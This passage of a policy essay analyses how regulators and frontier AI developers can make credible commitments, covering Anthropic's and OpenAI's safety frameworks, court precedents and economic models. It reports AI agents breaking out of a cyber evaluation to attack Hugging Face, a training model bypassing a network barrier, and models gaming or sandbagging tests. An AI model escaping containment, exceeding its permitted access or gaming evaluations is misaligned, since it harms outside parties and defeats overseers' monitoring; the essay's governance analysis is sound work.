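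If companies took such advice and promised less, the public could be worse off. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which careless developers move faster but risk a disaster in which they would lose everything. If carelessness makes them 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, developers drift towards carelessness even though society would prefer caution. Punishing all carelessness helps in that range, but it also stops useful risk-taking where the danger is small. The results are better when developers may choose whether to promise safety to each other and only those who break a promise are penalised. The model covers promises between rivals, not a regulator that changes its terms, but the scheme works because developers know what penalty they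 accept when they make a promise. If a developer expects its promises to become the starting point for further demands, it has a reason not to make any.

The record does not show whether developers have shaded. Hart and Moore assume that outsiders cannot observe shading, and CAISI's silence makes it even harder to detect. Developers could have kept handing over every model on the agreed day while their engineers volunteered less. CAISI's staff could look for signs of this, such as models that arrive closer to release or serious flaws they first hear about from outside researchers.

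### Willing cooperation and cooperation under threat

Anthropic had strong reasons to please the government whether or not it felt fairly treated. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". The company relied on federal contracts and had filed for a stock market listing, after a funding round in May that valued it at $965 billion. An open quarrel could have hindered the listing, and so could investors' fear that officials might switch off its models again. Relations had already been bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Constellation Research said the promised "collaboration" would probably look like regulation to most people.

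One way to tell willing from unwilling help is to look at what a developer does for a body that cannot punish it. Anthropic and OpenAI had given UK AISI early access for years though no law required it, which suggests that they value outside testing for its own sake, or at least for their reputation. When UK AISI and the White House wanted different things, Anthropic apparently followed the White House. Developers seem to be motivated both by the value they place on testing and by the threat of punishment, and the threat appears to prevail when the two conflict. The timing of Anthropic's June commitments also suggests some pressure.

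Cooperation under threat is still useful, because a tester with early access can find a dangerous flaw whatever the developer's motives. But a threat mainly secures help that officials can check. They can see whether a model arrived on time and whether two engineers came with it, but not whether the engineers mentioned all their concerns. The new federal task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This duty will probably bring in more reports, but it may also lead companies to define "incident" narrowly.

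Threats also make an agency's own promises less believable, because an agency that can compel help loses less when it forfeits goodwill. Suppose Halden's help is worth 10 a round when it is willing, and the agency can get 6 of that by threatening to restrict Heron. The agency then loses only the other 4 a round by breaking an understanding. With δ = 0.9, the largest gain it will turn down to keep the understanding falls from 90 to 36. If there is also a 40 per cent chance of a lapse each round, that figure falls from about 12 to less than 5.

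## Do developers keep their own thresholds?

Regulators also have reason to doubt developers. An agency that commits to fixed terms depends on the developer to maintain its safeguards, but developers wrote most of their promises to do so themselves and can rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In August, however, OpenAI halted some work on a new model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest danger level in its framework.

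### How a framework works as a promise

Regulators and the public may rely on a developer's frontier safety framework, for instance by deciding that a law isn't needed yet, but they have no contract to enforce.

Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the people who devised these frameworks expected them to work without ironclad commitments. They thought a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of lacking a safeguard it had publicly linked to safe development. Karnofsky developed the idea for these frameworks in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework as an employee.

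Karnofsky believes this happened at Anthropic. Making the company's models resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons required work from many departments with other priorities, and the published goal helped to get it. He has an interest in the policy's reputation, but he admits he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort.

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company may change the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect. These rules do not require advance notice or a regulator's consent, and they do not keep old promises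 in force for models already on the market.

Suppose Halden has such a clause in its own framework and promises there that Heron's classifier will block 950 of 1,000 test requests. If it blocks only 940, Halden's board could lower the figure to 930, publish the change, and release Heron the same day. This would look bad, but Halden would not have broken its framework. The European Commission, by comparison, needs months to change its threshold under the AI Act.

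### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's framework used to group safeguards into numbered "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. The company's list of changes shows that it has amended the framework often, sometimes making it stricter and sometimes looser.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A general argument about a model's capabilities replaces tests specified in advance; full assessments may be further apart | More discretion |
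| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The pledge to pause goes; regular Risk Reports and public safety goals arrive | Looser on release, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The company must disclose that it has redacted a report; fewer employees must receive the unredacted text | Mixed |

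Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company argued that protection against insiders was unnecessary at this level because the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument is reasonable, but Karnofsky adds that stopping such employees would have been "an unrealistic goal" in the time available. A regulator could not have told from the published explanation how much each reason mattered.

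Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was a much larger change. Previously, the company could deploy only models that were far enough below the capability thresholds or had the safeguards required above them. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. The new version removes that language. It keeps the existing safeguards but turns stronger ones for future models, such as protection against theft by most state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry.

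Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that it is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety, and the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth.
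- One company could probably not meet the highest requirements alone. A report from the research institute RAND described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

If Anthropic paused while others continued, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Loosening a threshold, like tightening one, is justified if new evidence would have changed the original terms. Anthropic's first reason meets this standard best, because the company learned only from experience how ambiguous the tests were. The argument about competitors is weaker as new evidence, because the old policy already had an escape clause for that case. Williams and Freund trace the clause through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if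 a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky himself writes that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery.

The escape clause also made the old pledge conditional. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under the new version, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them in certain cases. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary. It may also pause in other cases, but it has not promised to.

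Suppose Halden and its only rival both adopt the second of these rules. If each sees that the other has strong safeguards, both must keep them. If both have weak safeguards, neither has to strengthen them first, so both can leave them weak without breaking a promise. The companies may not know which situation they are in because, as Karnofsky admits, companies can hardly judge each other's safeguards. A regulator that tested both companies' safeguards could supply the missing evidence.

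Critics mostly accepted that pausing alone might not work, but objected that Anthropic had let people believe it had committed to doing so. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that a company has not committed to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time". He recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another commenter said that people had chosen careers because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, but he conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

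The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, made the same criticism but gave the company credit for dropping the pledge openly and for not waiting until just before a release. Williams and Freund also came to prefer an honest change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they warn that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without also publishing the new reports.

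This is a commitment problem. The pledge demanded little of Anthropic in 2023, when the dangerous capabilities seemed distant, and it earned the company trust. By 2026 the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years, and keeping the pledge could have meant stopping for years while competitors continued.

### Pressure to judge a model below the threshold

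Karnofsky also argues that the pledge damaged the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy required a pause or slowdown that could be "extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

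The mechanism requires an ambiguous test, where the evidence could support either conclusion and employees can sincerely choose the one more convenient for the company. If the result is clear, the company must either accept the consequence or lie.

Suppose Halden's framework requires a pause if Heron can attack computer networks on its own. The pause would cost $90 million. If Halden declares Heron below the threshold and is wrong, it loses $150 million from lawsuits and lost customers. Halden therefore declares the threshold crossed only if it puts the chance above 90/150, or 60 per cent. Now suppose that crossing the threshold only requires Halden to add a $15 million monitoring team. Halden will then declare it crossed if it puts the chance above 10 per cent.

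If the tests leave Halden's engineers 40 per cent confident that the model has crossed the threshold, the stricter rule leads to no action, while the milder one leads to an honest declaration and a monitoring team. Above 60 per cent, the stricter rule protects the public better. The better rule therefore depends on how often the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it often is.

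Developers who hide good results to avoid harder targets fear what officials will do next, but here the pressure comes from a rule the company wrote for itself. The remedy also differs. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which must describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Karnofsky expects the company to be more honest in these reports because what it reports no longer triggers drastic consequences. But if an agency ordered a pause whenever a company reported high risk, the pressure would return. An agency that wants to attach severe consequences to a test should have someone other than the company run it.

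Karnofsky was defending a change he had promoted for about a year, so this account suited his case. Critics could reply that a company that lets pressure distort its judgement needs firmer outside control rather than milder promises. He partly agrees, since he writes that "we can't leave this up to the companies" is true.

A rule can also relieve the pressure by changing what the company has to prove. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, although it had not established that its model was dangerous. The safeguards were affordable, so this fits the example, in which a milder consequence leads to an earlier declaration. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 is harder for the theory to explain, because acting on a mere possibility was expensive.

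### How OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two main levels of capability in each of three areas: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The framework also has an escape clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This makes it harder to loosen the requirements quietly. But OpenAI itself would judge whether overall risk had increased,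 which is difficult to establish when a more dangerous model is already available elsewhere.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company stopped some research at once and let each part resume only after a review.

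OpenAI then said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a different model. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

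OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described further delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and much of the research involving Astra were still on hold. A new monitoring system alerted staff to suspicious behaviour, and they had to stop the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

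OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). AFP reported that selected customers began to receive the model on 3 September. Axios had reported two days earlier that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The threshold delayed work and limited access to the most dangerous abilities, but OpenAI still released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning.

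It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from the framework. OpenAI had just been embarrassed by its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and had seen the government shut down Fable 5 in June. Either event would have given it a reason for caution even without a threshold. In terms of the earlier example, the attack had made it worse to wrongly declare a model safe. Still, the framework's definition of Critical, written more than a year before, made it harder to argue that Astra's abilities were nothing special. OpenAI's two August posts do not invoke the escape clause.

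The company also went beyond its framework. After a model in training bypassed a network barrier on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It then held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes "safety cases" (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI now also trains frontier models without live internet access.

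OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be the published text, so the company's practice now goes further than its written commitments. This is good for safety at present, but a regulator cannot count on practices outside the framework, because OpenAI could relax them without amending it.

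### What state laws add

State laws turn some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

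SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework. It sets no minimum for the safeguards, and nobody has to approve the developer's justification. Halden would break the law if it released Heron with a score of 940 while its framework promised 950, but it would comply if it first lowered the figure to 930. It could wait up to 30 days to tell the public why. Anthropic's amendment clause is stricter on timing, because it requires the new version to be public by the day it takes effect.

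Anthropic notes in its announcement that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. A commenter on Karnofsky's post adds that both states require developers to follow their frameworks, but says Anthropic had rewritten its policy so that following it no longer committed the company to much. A law that punishes companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones gives them a reason to promise less, or to use words like "strive" and "aim".

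Companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly applies parts of the company's wider approach to specific regulatory obligations, and it includes a section on how OpenAI updates the framework and approves changes. The separation is practical because laws define risks in their own terms. But a pledge that appears only in the voluntary document may have no legal force, and a company can withdraw it without changing the document that the state enforces.

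These laws still make changes easier to see. A regulator can ask whether the new evidence supports a published justification, and can compare that justification with what competitors say about the same problem. Developers get less information in return when officials change an unpublished federal framework.

### How the freedom to amend affects the regulator

An agency that promises to keep Heron's threshold at 950 gives up its simplest way of responding if Halden weakens another safeguard. Suppose Halden voluntarily runs a monitoring team that prevents $30 million of damage a year. If Halden disbands the team, the agency could prevent $20 million of that damage by tightening the threshold, but only if it hasn't promised to leave the threshold alone. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Halden disbands the team, the promise costs the public an expected $6 million a year.

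Suppose also that the promise would lead Halden to invest more in safeguards, which would bring the public $10 million in benefits. The agency should then make the promise. If the chance that Halden disbands the team rises above 50 per cent, the expected cost exceeds $10 million, and the agency should refuse. Halden's freedom to amend its framework can therefore prevent it from getting the stable terms it wants from the agency.

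A sensible agency would adjust the 30 per cent estimate for each company's record. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge should raise the estimate for promises about future models, which would be expensive to keep. It is weaker evidence about safeguards already running, which the company did not lower. OpenAI's treatment of Astra should reduce the estimate somewhat, at least while the July attack is recent.

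Karnofsky saw that the new policy might lead regulators to dismiss companies' safety recommendations as cheap talk, or to conclude that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. He thought both conclusions were mostly true. The second gives an agency reason to set its own binding terms, but also to keep them open to change, because it can't rely on the developer's promises to cover whatever those terms leave out.

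Karnofsky observes that policymakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody does yet. He welcomes this as a way for good practice to spread into law. But the prospect of their commitments becoming law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Halden and the agency could then each wait for the other to make the first firm promise.

They could avoid this by making the promises depend on each other. The agency would keep the threshold at 950 as long as Halden kept its monitoring team and its classifier at the agreed strength, and Halden could freely change the rest of its framework. If Halden weakened a safeguard the agency relied on, it would lose the fixed threshold, which is a larger and more certain penalty than embarrassment.

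## Can a government bind itself, and when should it refuse to?

The agency could promise to keep Heron's threshold at 950 as long as Halden maintained its own safeguards. If the agency broke that promise, Halden might win money under American law, but it could hardly ever make the government keep the threshold unchanged. Whether the agency should make such a promise depends mainly on how much harm could come to light after Heron's release.

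### The savings banks that sued

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). About 435 savings banks failed between 1981 and 1983, and the federal body that insured their deposits could not afford to close all the insolvent ones. Regulators therefore persuaded healthy banks and outside investors to take them over, offering these buyers favourable accounting treatment because they had little cash to offer.

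In 1981, for example, a bank called Glendale took over a Florida bank whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Regulators let Glendale record goodwill from the takeover, an asset that existed only on paper, count it towards the reserves that every savings bank had to hold, and write it off over 40 years. Without this treatment, the takeover would have immediately made Glendale insolvent by about $460 million.

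In 1989 Congress forbade savings banks to count such goodwill. Glendale and the owners of two other banks sued. Regulators had seized and liquidated those two banks for missing the new requirements, while Glendale had survived by raising private capital. Seven of the nine justices agreed that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

The government argued that the documents had only described its policy at the time. The justices found this implausible, because Glendale would have been irrational to stake its existence on a policy that regulators often changed. The contracts also incorporated the regulators' resolutions on goodwill, and neither side could alter that promise without the other's written agreement. No public document on CAISI's testing contains a comparable term. In his letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements.

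The lead opinion read the contracts as a promise to pay if the law changed, not a promise that the law would stay the same. It borrowed an example from the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which a man who promises that it will rain tomorrow cannot make it rain, but can agree to bear the loss if it stays dry. The regulators likewise could not stop Congress from changing the law. Glendale still had to obey the new law and asked only for money.

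### The government's defences

Under the "unmistakability" doctrine, American courts presume that a government keeps its sovereign powers, such as the power to tax, unless a contract unmistakably surrenders them. In *Bowen*, California had enrolled public employees in the federal Social Security scheme under an agreement that let it withdraw them. Congress abolished the right to withdraw in 1983, and California lost its challenge.

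The justices disagreed about how the unmistakability doctrine affected the savings banks' claims. Four thought it irrelevant, because Congress could pay damages and still regulate as it liked. Three thought it applied but was satisfied, because the regulators' promises had been clear enough. Halden would therefore be wise to ask for a clause that meets the stricter test, such as a promise that the agency will pay Halden's costs if any federal rule raises the threshold above 950 within two years. Halden would also have to be careful about what it claimed. Under the lead opinion, refunding a tax amounts to an exemption from it, so a claim for a refund has to pass the unmistakability test. If Halden ignored a new threshold and then asked for its fines back, a court could treat that claim the same way.

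A second defence covers acts that are "public and general". Horowitz bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, but another federal body then stopped rail freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his arrived. He recovered nothing, because the embargo was a general measure that affected his contract only incidentally. In the savings bank case, three justices thought the 1989 law did not qualify as general, since much of its effect was to release the government from its own contracts. Four agreed that the defence would fail even if the law were general, because the contracts had placed the risk of a new law on the government.

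A rule that raised the threshold for every frontier model after the discovery of a new kind of attack would probably count as public and general. The June letter restricting one company's two models is harder to describe that way. But Anthropic would first have needed a contract that placed the risk of such a restriction on the government, and no such contract is public.

A government may be unable to bargain away some of its powers. Mississippi granted a company a charter to run lotteries, then outlawed lotteries a year later. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because a state cannot sell its power to protect the public. A promise to leave a dangerous model on the market looks much like that charter. Officials also need legal authority to make promises about money. A statute had allowed the deposit insurer to guarantee banks against losses from a takeover, but Executive Order 14409 creates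 no enforceable rights against the United States. An agency that wanted to insure Halden against new rules would probably have to ask Congress for that authority first.

Often the contract itself leaves the government free to change the rules. In 2008 two companies leased 5,760 acres of seabed for oil and gas and paid $23.2 million up front (Justia, *Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States*, 2014). Two years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge spill. The government then changed how companies had to calculate their worst possible spill, which changed the size of the bond they had to post (ELR, *Century Exploration New Orleans LLC v. United States*, 2014). The companies sued for breach of contract and lost. Their lease was subject to future rules under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, and the court found that the government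 had made the change under that act rather than the Oil Pollution Act (Justia, 2014). When the companies appealed, the Justice Department (2015) pointed out that the lease also referred to "all other applicable statutes and regulations".

Halden would be in the same position if its agreement let the agency adjust the threshold as technology advances. The new demand might be costly and seem unfair, but Halden would have agreed to it in advance.

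### Legitimate expectations in EU and English law

European courts can protect a company that relied on an official assurance even if it has no contract. In EU law, a "legitimate expectation" requires precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from the authorities. In the classic case, *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted public money to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new quotas depended on production in a year when he had produced none. The Court of Justice held that the Community could not penalise him for using its own scheme, and in 1992 it held the Community liable to compensate farmers in his position.

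The same court has repeatedly held that traders cannot expect a rule to stay unchanged when the institutions have discretion to alter it. Halden would therefore find it hard to object if the European Commission lowered the AI Act's compute threshold, because the Act itself provides for such changes. A declaration under Article 93 that there are "no further grounds for action" against a model is closer to a precise assurance, but Halden could hardly rely on it if someone later found a danger that neither side had known about.

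English law can hold officials to a clear promise made to a few people, whereas Glendale could get only money. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised severely disabled patients a home for life and then decided to close the building. The Court of Appeal stopped the closure because breaking the promise would have been an abuse of power and no overriding public interest justified it. But the authority's reasons were mainly financial, and judges are much more reluctant to overrule officials on national security or broad policy. They also seldom award damages for a disappointed expectation. A developer might win only a fairer hearing, after which officials could lawfully reach the same decision.

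In all three systems, a developer with a strong case can more easily obtain compensation or a better procedure than the right to keep selling a model that the government considers dangerous. It may also wait years for a judgment. The savings banks got theirs from the Supreme Court seven years after Congress changed the law, and Halden would probably have replaced Heron long before then.

### Would compensation be enough?

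Compensation could solve the commitment problem in the first example, where raising the threshold after release costs Halden $30 million and saves the public $35 million. If the agency has to pay that $30 million, Halden still makes $20 million, so it releases Heron. The public gains $80 million from the use of Heron and $35 million from the higher threshold, and pays $30 million, for a net gain of $85 million. Halden and the public together gain $105 million, compared with $100 million if the threshold is fixed and nothing if Halden withholds Heron because it expects to bear the cost of a higher threshold. In this case, the agency does better to promise compensation than to promise never to change the threshold.

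Real compensation would be harder to make work. The lead opinion in the savings bank case admits that such promises may deter necessary regulation by making it more expensive. A centre with CAISI's budget of $10 million could not pay even one such claim. If the government paid for the repairs whenever a bad safeguard failed, Halden would have less reason to build a good one, so the agreement would have to exclude dangers Halden could have prevented.

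The savings banks also show why an agency might promise too much. Regulators promised favourable accounting because they were short of cash. A congressional committee later found that accounting "gimmicks" and lower reserve requirements had hidden the industry's worsening condition and kept weak banks open. By one estimate, the whole crisis had cost the public $140 billion by 1995. A poorly funded testing centre may be similarly tempted. It cannot pay developers for early access to their models, but it can offer to treat them leniently later, leaving other people to bear the consequences.

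### Commitment and flexibility

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how far people should restrict their own future choices. In its model, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now and spending later. Before deciding, she will learn how urgent her present needs are, but she will also be tempted to spend too much. She would do best to keep every option open if she faced no temptation, and to fix the amount in advance if she had nothing to learn. When she is both tempted and uncertain, and only she can observe her needs, the best rule under certain conditions is to require a minimum level of saving and leave her free to save more.

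The paper applies the same reasoning to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, and finds that the best rule is then a cap on spending. An agency may have a similar bias, since people blame it for attacks but not for a developer's lost sales. Suppose the agency always treats a model with true danger θ as if the danger were θ/β, where β is less than 1. If β is 0.8, it treats every danger as 1.25 times its true size.

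Now suppose the danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. When it is above 1.2, the agency wants stricter terms than even the worst possible danger would justify, so a limit on strictness is useful there. The best limit is lower, at the terms the agency would choose for a danger of 1.0. Those terms suit a danger of 1.25, the average of all dangers between 1.0 and 1.5. When the danger is below 1.0, the agency decides freely, and its terms are still somewhat too strict, but it can use what it knows.

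This rule is optimal only if large dangers do not become rare too quickly within the range where the agency is free to choose. Let F(θ) be the probability that the danger is at most θ, and f(θ) its density. The condition is that

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises through that range. With β = 0.8, this means that a 1 per cent increase in θ may reduce the density by at most about 6 per cent. If the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the paper's other results. They showed that the best arrangement may include deliberate waste, even for the people with the most urgent needs. An agency's equivalent might be a slow and expensive procedure for imposing the strictest terms, which officials would go through only if they were really worried.

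The answer also changes if there is no upper limit to the danger. Amador and colleagues consider a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are uncommon but can be enormous. With β = 0.8, the agency should have complete discretion if the dangers above any given level average more than 1.25 times that level, and none if they average less. This result is hard to apply to AI because nobody has good data on the most extreme harms, and a small change in the assumptions about them can switch the advice between complete discretion and none.

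A savings model applies only partly to regulation. Its assumption about private information fits quite well, since an agency's evidence may be classified. If everyone could see the danger, the parties could write the right response into the agreement. But the model excludes payments, so it can't represent compensation of the kind Glendale sought, and nobody in it invests because of the decision-maker's promises. Commitment in the model helps only by restraining a known bias, whereas Kydland and Prescott's government has no bias and still gains from the ability to commit.

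The bias could also run the other way. An agency that is afraid to withdraw a popular model would need a minimum level of strictness instead of a maximum. Halac and Yared add that shocks to a government often persist, and that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every shock. Shocks persist in AI too, where a new attack technique keeps working until somebody fixes the weakness. An agency therefore has good reason to accept some limits on its discretion, but not enough information to calculate where they should be.

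### When fixed terms cost more than they save

Suppose fixed terms would avoid the $25 million loss from underinvestment in the earlier example, but would also prevent the agency from acting against a $500 million harm. If the chance that this harm comes to light after release is p, fixed terms cost the public an expected $500p million. They are better only if this is less than $25 million, which means p must be below 5 per cent.

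Flexible terms have another cost, because the agency may restrict a model that is safe. Let q be the chance of such a false alarm when there is no harm to prevent, and suppose a false alarm costs $100 million. Fixed terms then save 25 + 100q(1 − p) million dollars. If the possible harm is H million dollars, they are better as long as p is below

(25 + 100q)/(H + 100q).

| Possible harm (millions) | No false alarms | False alarm chance 20% | False alarm chance 50% |
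|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| $500 | 5% | 8.7% | 13.6% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| $10,000 | 0.25% | 0.45% | 0.75% |

Each figure is the highest chance of harm at which fixed terms are worthwhile. False alarms make fixed terms more attractive, but the size of the harm matters more. An agency that raises a false alarm half the time should still keep its freedom to act if there is a 3 per cent chance of a $2.5 billion harm. When the possible harm is only $100 million, the same agency should accept fixed terms unless the harm is more likely than not.

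The figures hold only if an agency that is free to act always does so in time. If it would prevent the $500 million harm in only 60 per cent of cases, its freedom is worth less, and without false alarms the limit rises from 5 to 8.3 per cent. The risk also grows with the length of the promise. A 0.5 per cent chance of discovering the harm each month adds up to 4.9 per cent over ten months and about 11 per cent over two years. The agency could therefore promise Halden ten months but not two years, if ten months is long enough to make Halden invest. The calculation also leaves out exceptions, which real agreements can combine with fixed terms.

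### Reasons to keep discretion over AI

One reason to revise a threshold is that the test behind it loses its meaning. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. An AI model can adapt to a test without anyone planning it, because training rewards whatever raises the score. OpenAI found, for instance, that several standard tests had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

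The tests in that example were public. The agency's 1,000 requests would stay useful longer if it kept them secret, but Halden would still learn something from each result. To check whether this has made the test less reliable, the agency could write 1,000 new requests of the same kinds. Suppose the classifier still blocks 970 of the old requests but only 880 of the new ones. Raising the threshold on the old requests to 990 would only encourage more practice on them. The agency should instead use the new requests and keep the threshold at 950, which restores the protection both sides originally agreed on. Halden would have to pay for the improvement from 880 to 950 and might say the agency had tightened the requirement. But if the agency had promised never to change the test, it would have accepted protection that weakened over time.

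The essay recommends that every major evaluation framework expire unless somebody confirms that it still works. This would also help developers, who would know from the start when a test was due for replacement.

Regulators may also discover a capability only after release. The essay cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing beforehand. Poor monitoring is a reason to give the agency discretion, because the agency may still have much to learn about a released model. It also makes false alarms more likely, because the agency may have weak evidence when it decides to act.

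The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began as a test of OpenAI's agents, shows how far a test can go beyond what it was meant to cover. An agency that had promised in June to add no conditions could not have responded by requiring OpenAI to monitor the models it tests. The incident only partly supports government discretion, since the agents were still being tested and OpenAI stopped some of its research without an order. But the victim, Hugging Face, had taken no part in OpenAI's safety decisions. Halden can accept more risk to its own money in return for stable terms, but neither it nor the agency can accept risks on behalf of outsiders like Hugging Face.

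The technology also changes faster than most laws. Leicht's *A Moving Target*, written just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, gives the EU's AI Act as an example. Its drafters first concentrated on finished AI systems, then added a threshold based on the computing power used in training. Developers later found they could improve a model by letting it compute for longer when answering, which that threshold does not measure. Leicht calls tying oneself to the mast an honourable idea that fails when somebody may have to act urgently. Leicht is just as sceptical of rules that take effect when a stated condition is met, because a vague condition leaves developers uncertain and a precise one lets them train for the test or deliberately do badly on it.

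*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, is more hopeful. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build up expertise and flexible legal powers, including definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock expect this to cost taxpayers some money and companies almost nothing. That seems too optimistic, because the prospect of tighter rules alone can lead Halden to spend less on safeguards. The expertise they recommend would reduce this effect, though, since officials who understand the models should raise fewer false alarms.

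### The case against unlimited discretion

Officials can use a power meant for emergencies to punish a critic, reward an ally or look decisive, and outsiders may be unable to tell, especially if the evidence is secret. The Fable 5 restriction raised this suspicion because it came in a letter that gave no reasons, after a quarrel over military uses of Anthropic's models. These circumstances are consistent with a political motive but don't prove one.

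Discretion can also make an agency too lenient. A developer with friends in government may persuade officials to overlook a failed test, and the agency will find it harder to refuse if no rule requires it to. The person who sets the limits in the savings model knows which way she will be tempted, but legislators who set limits for an agency do not know whether its future leaders will be too harsh or too lenient, or to whom.

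Political restrictions have the same effect in the table as false alarms. If they raise q from 20 to 50 per cent, fixed terms become worthwhile in more cases, but not when the possible harm is very large. Fear of abuse is therefore a good reason to remove an agency's discretion over minor harms, but for catastrophic harms it is a better reason to control how the agency uses its discretion.

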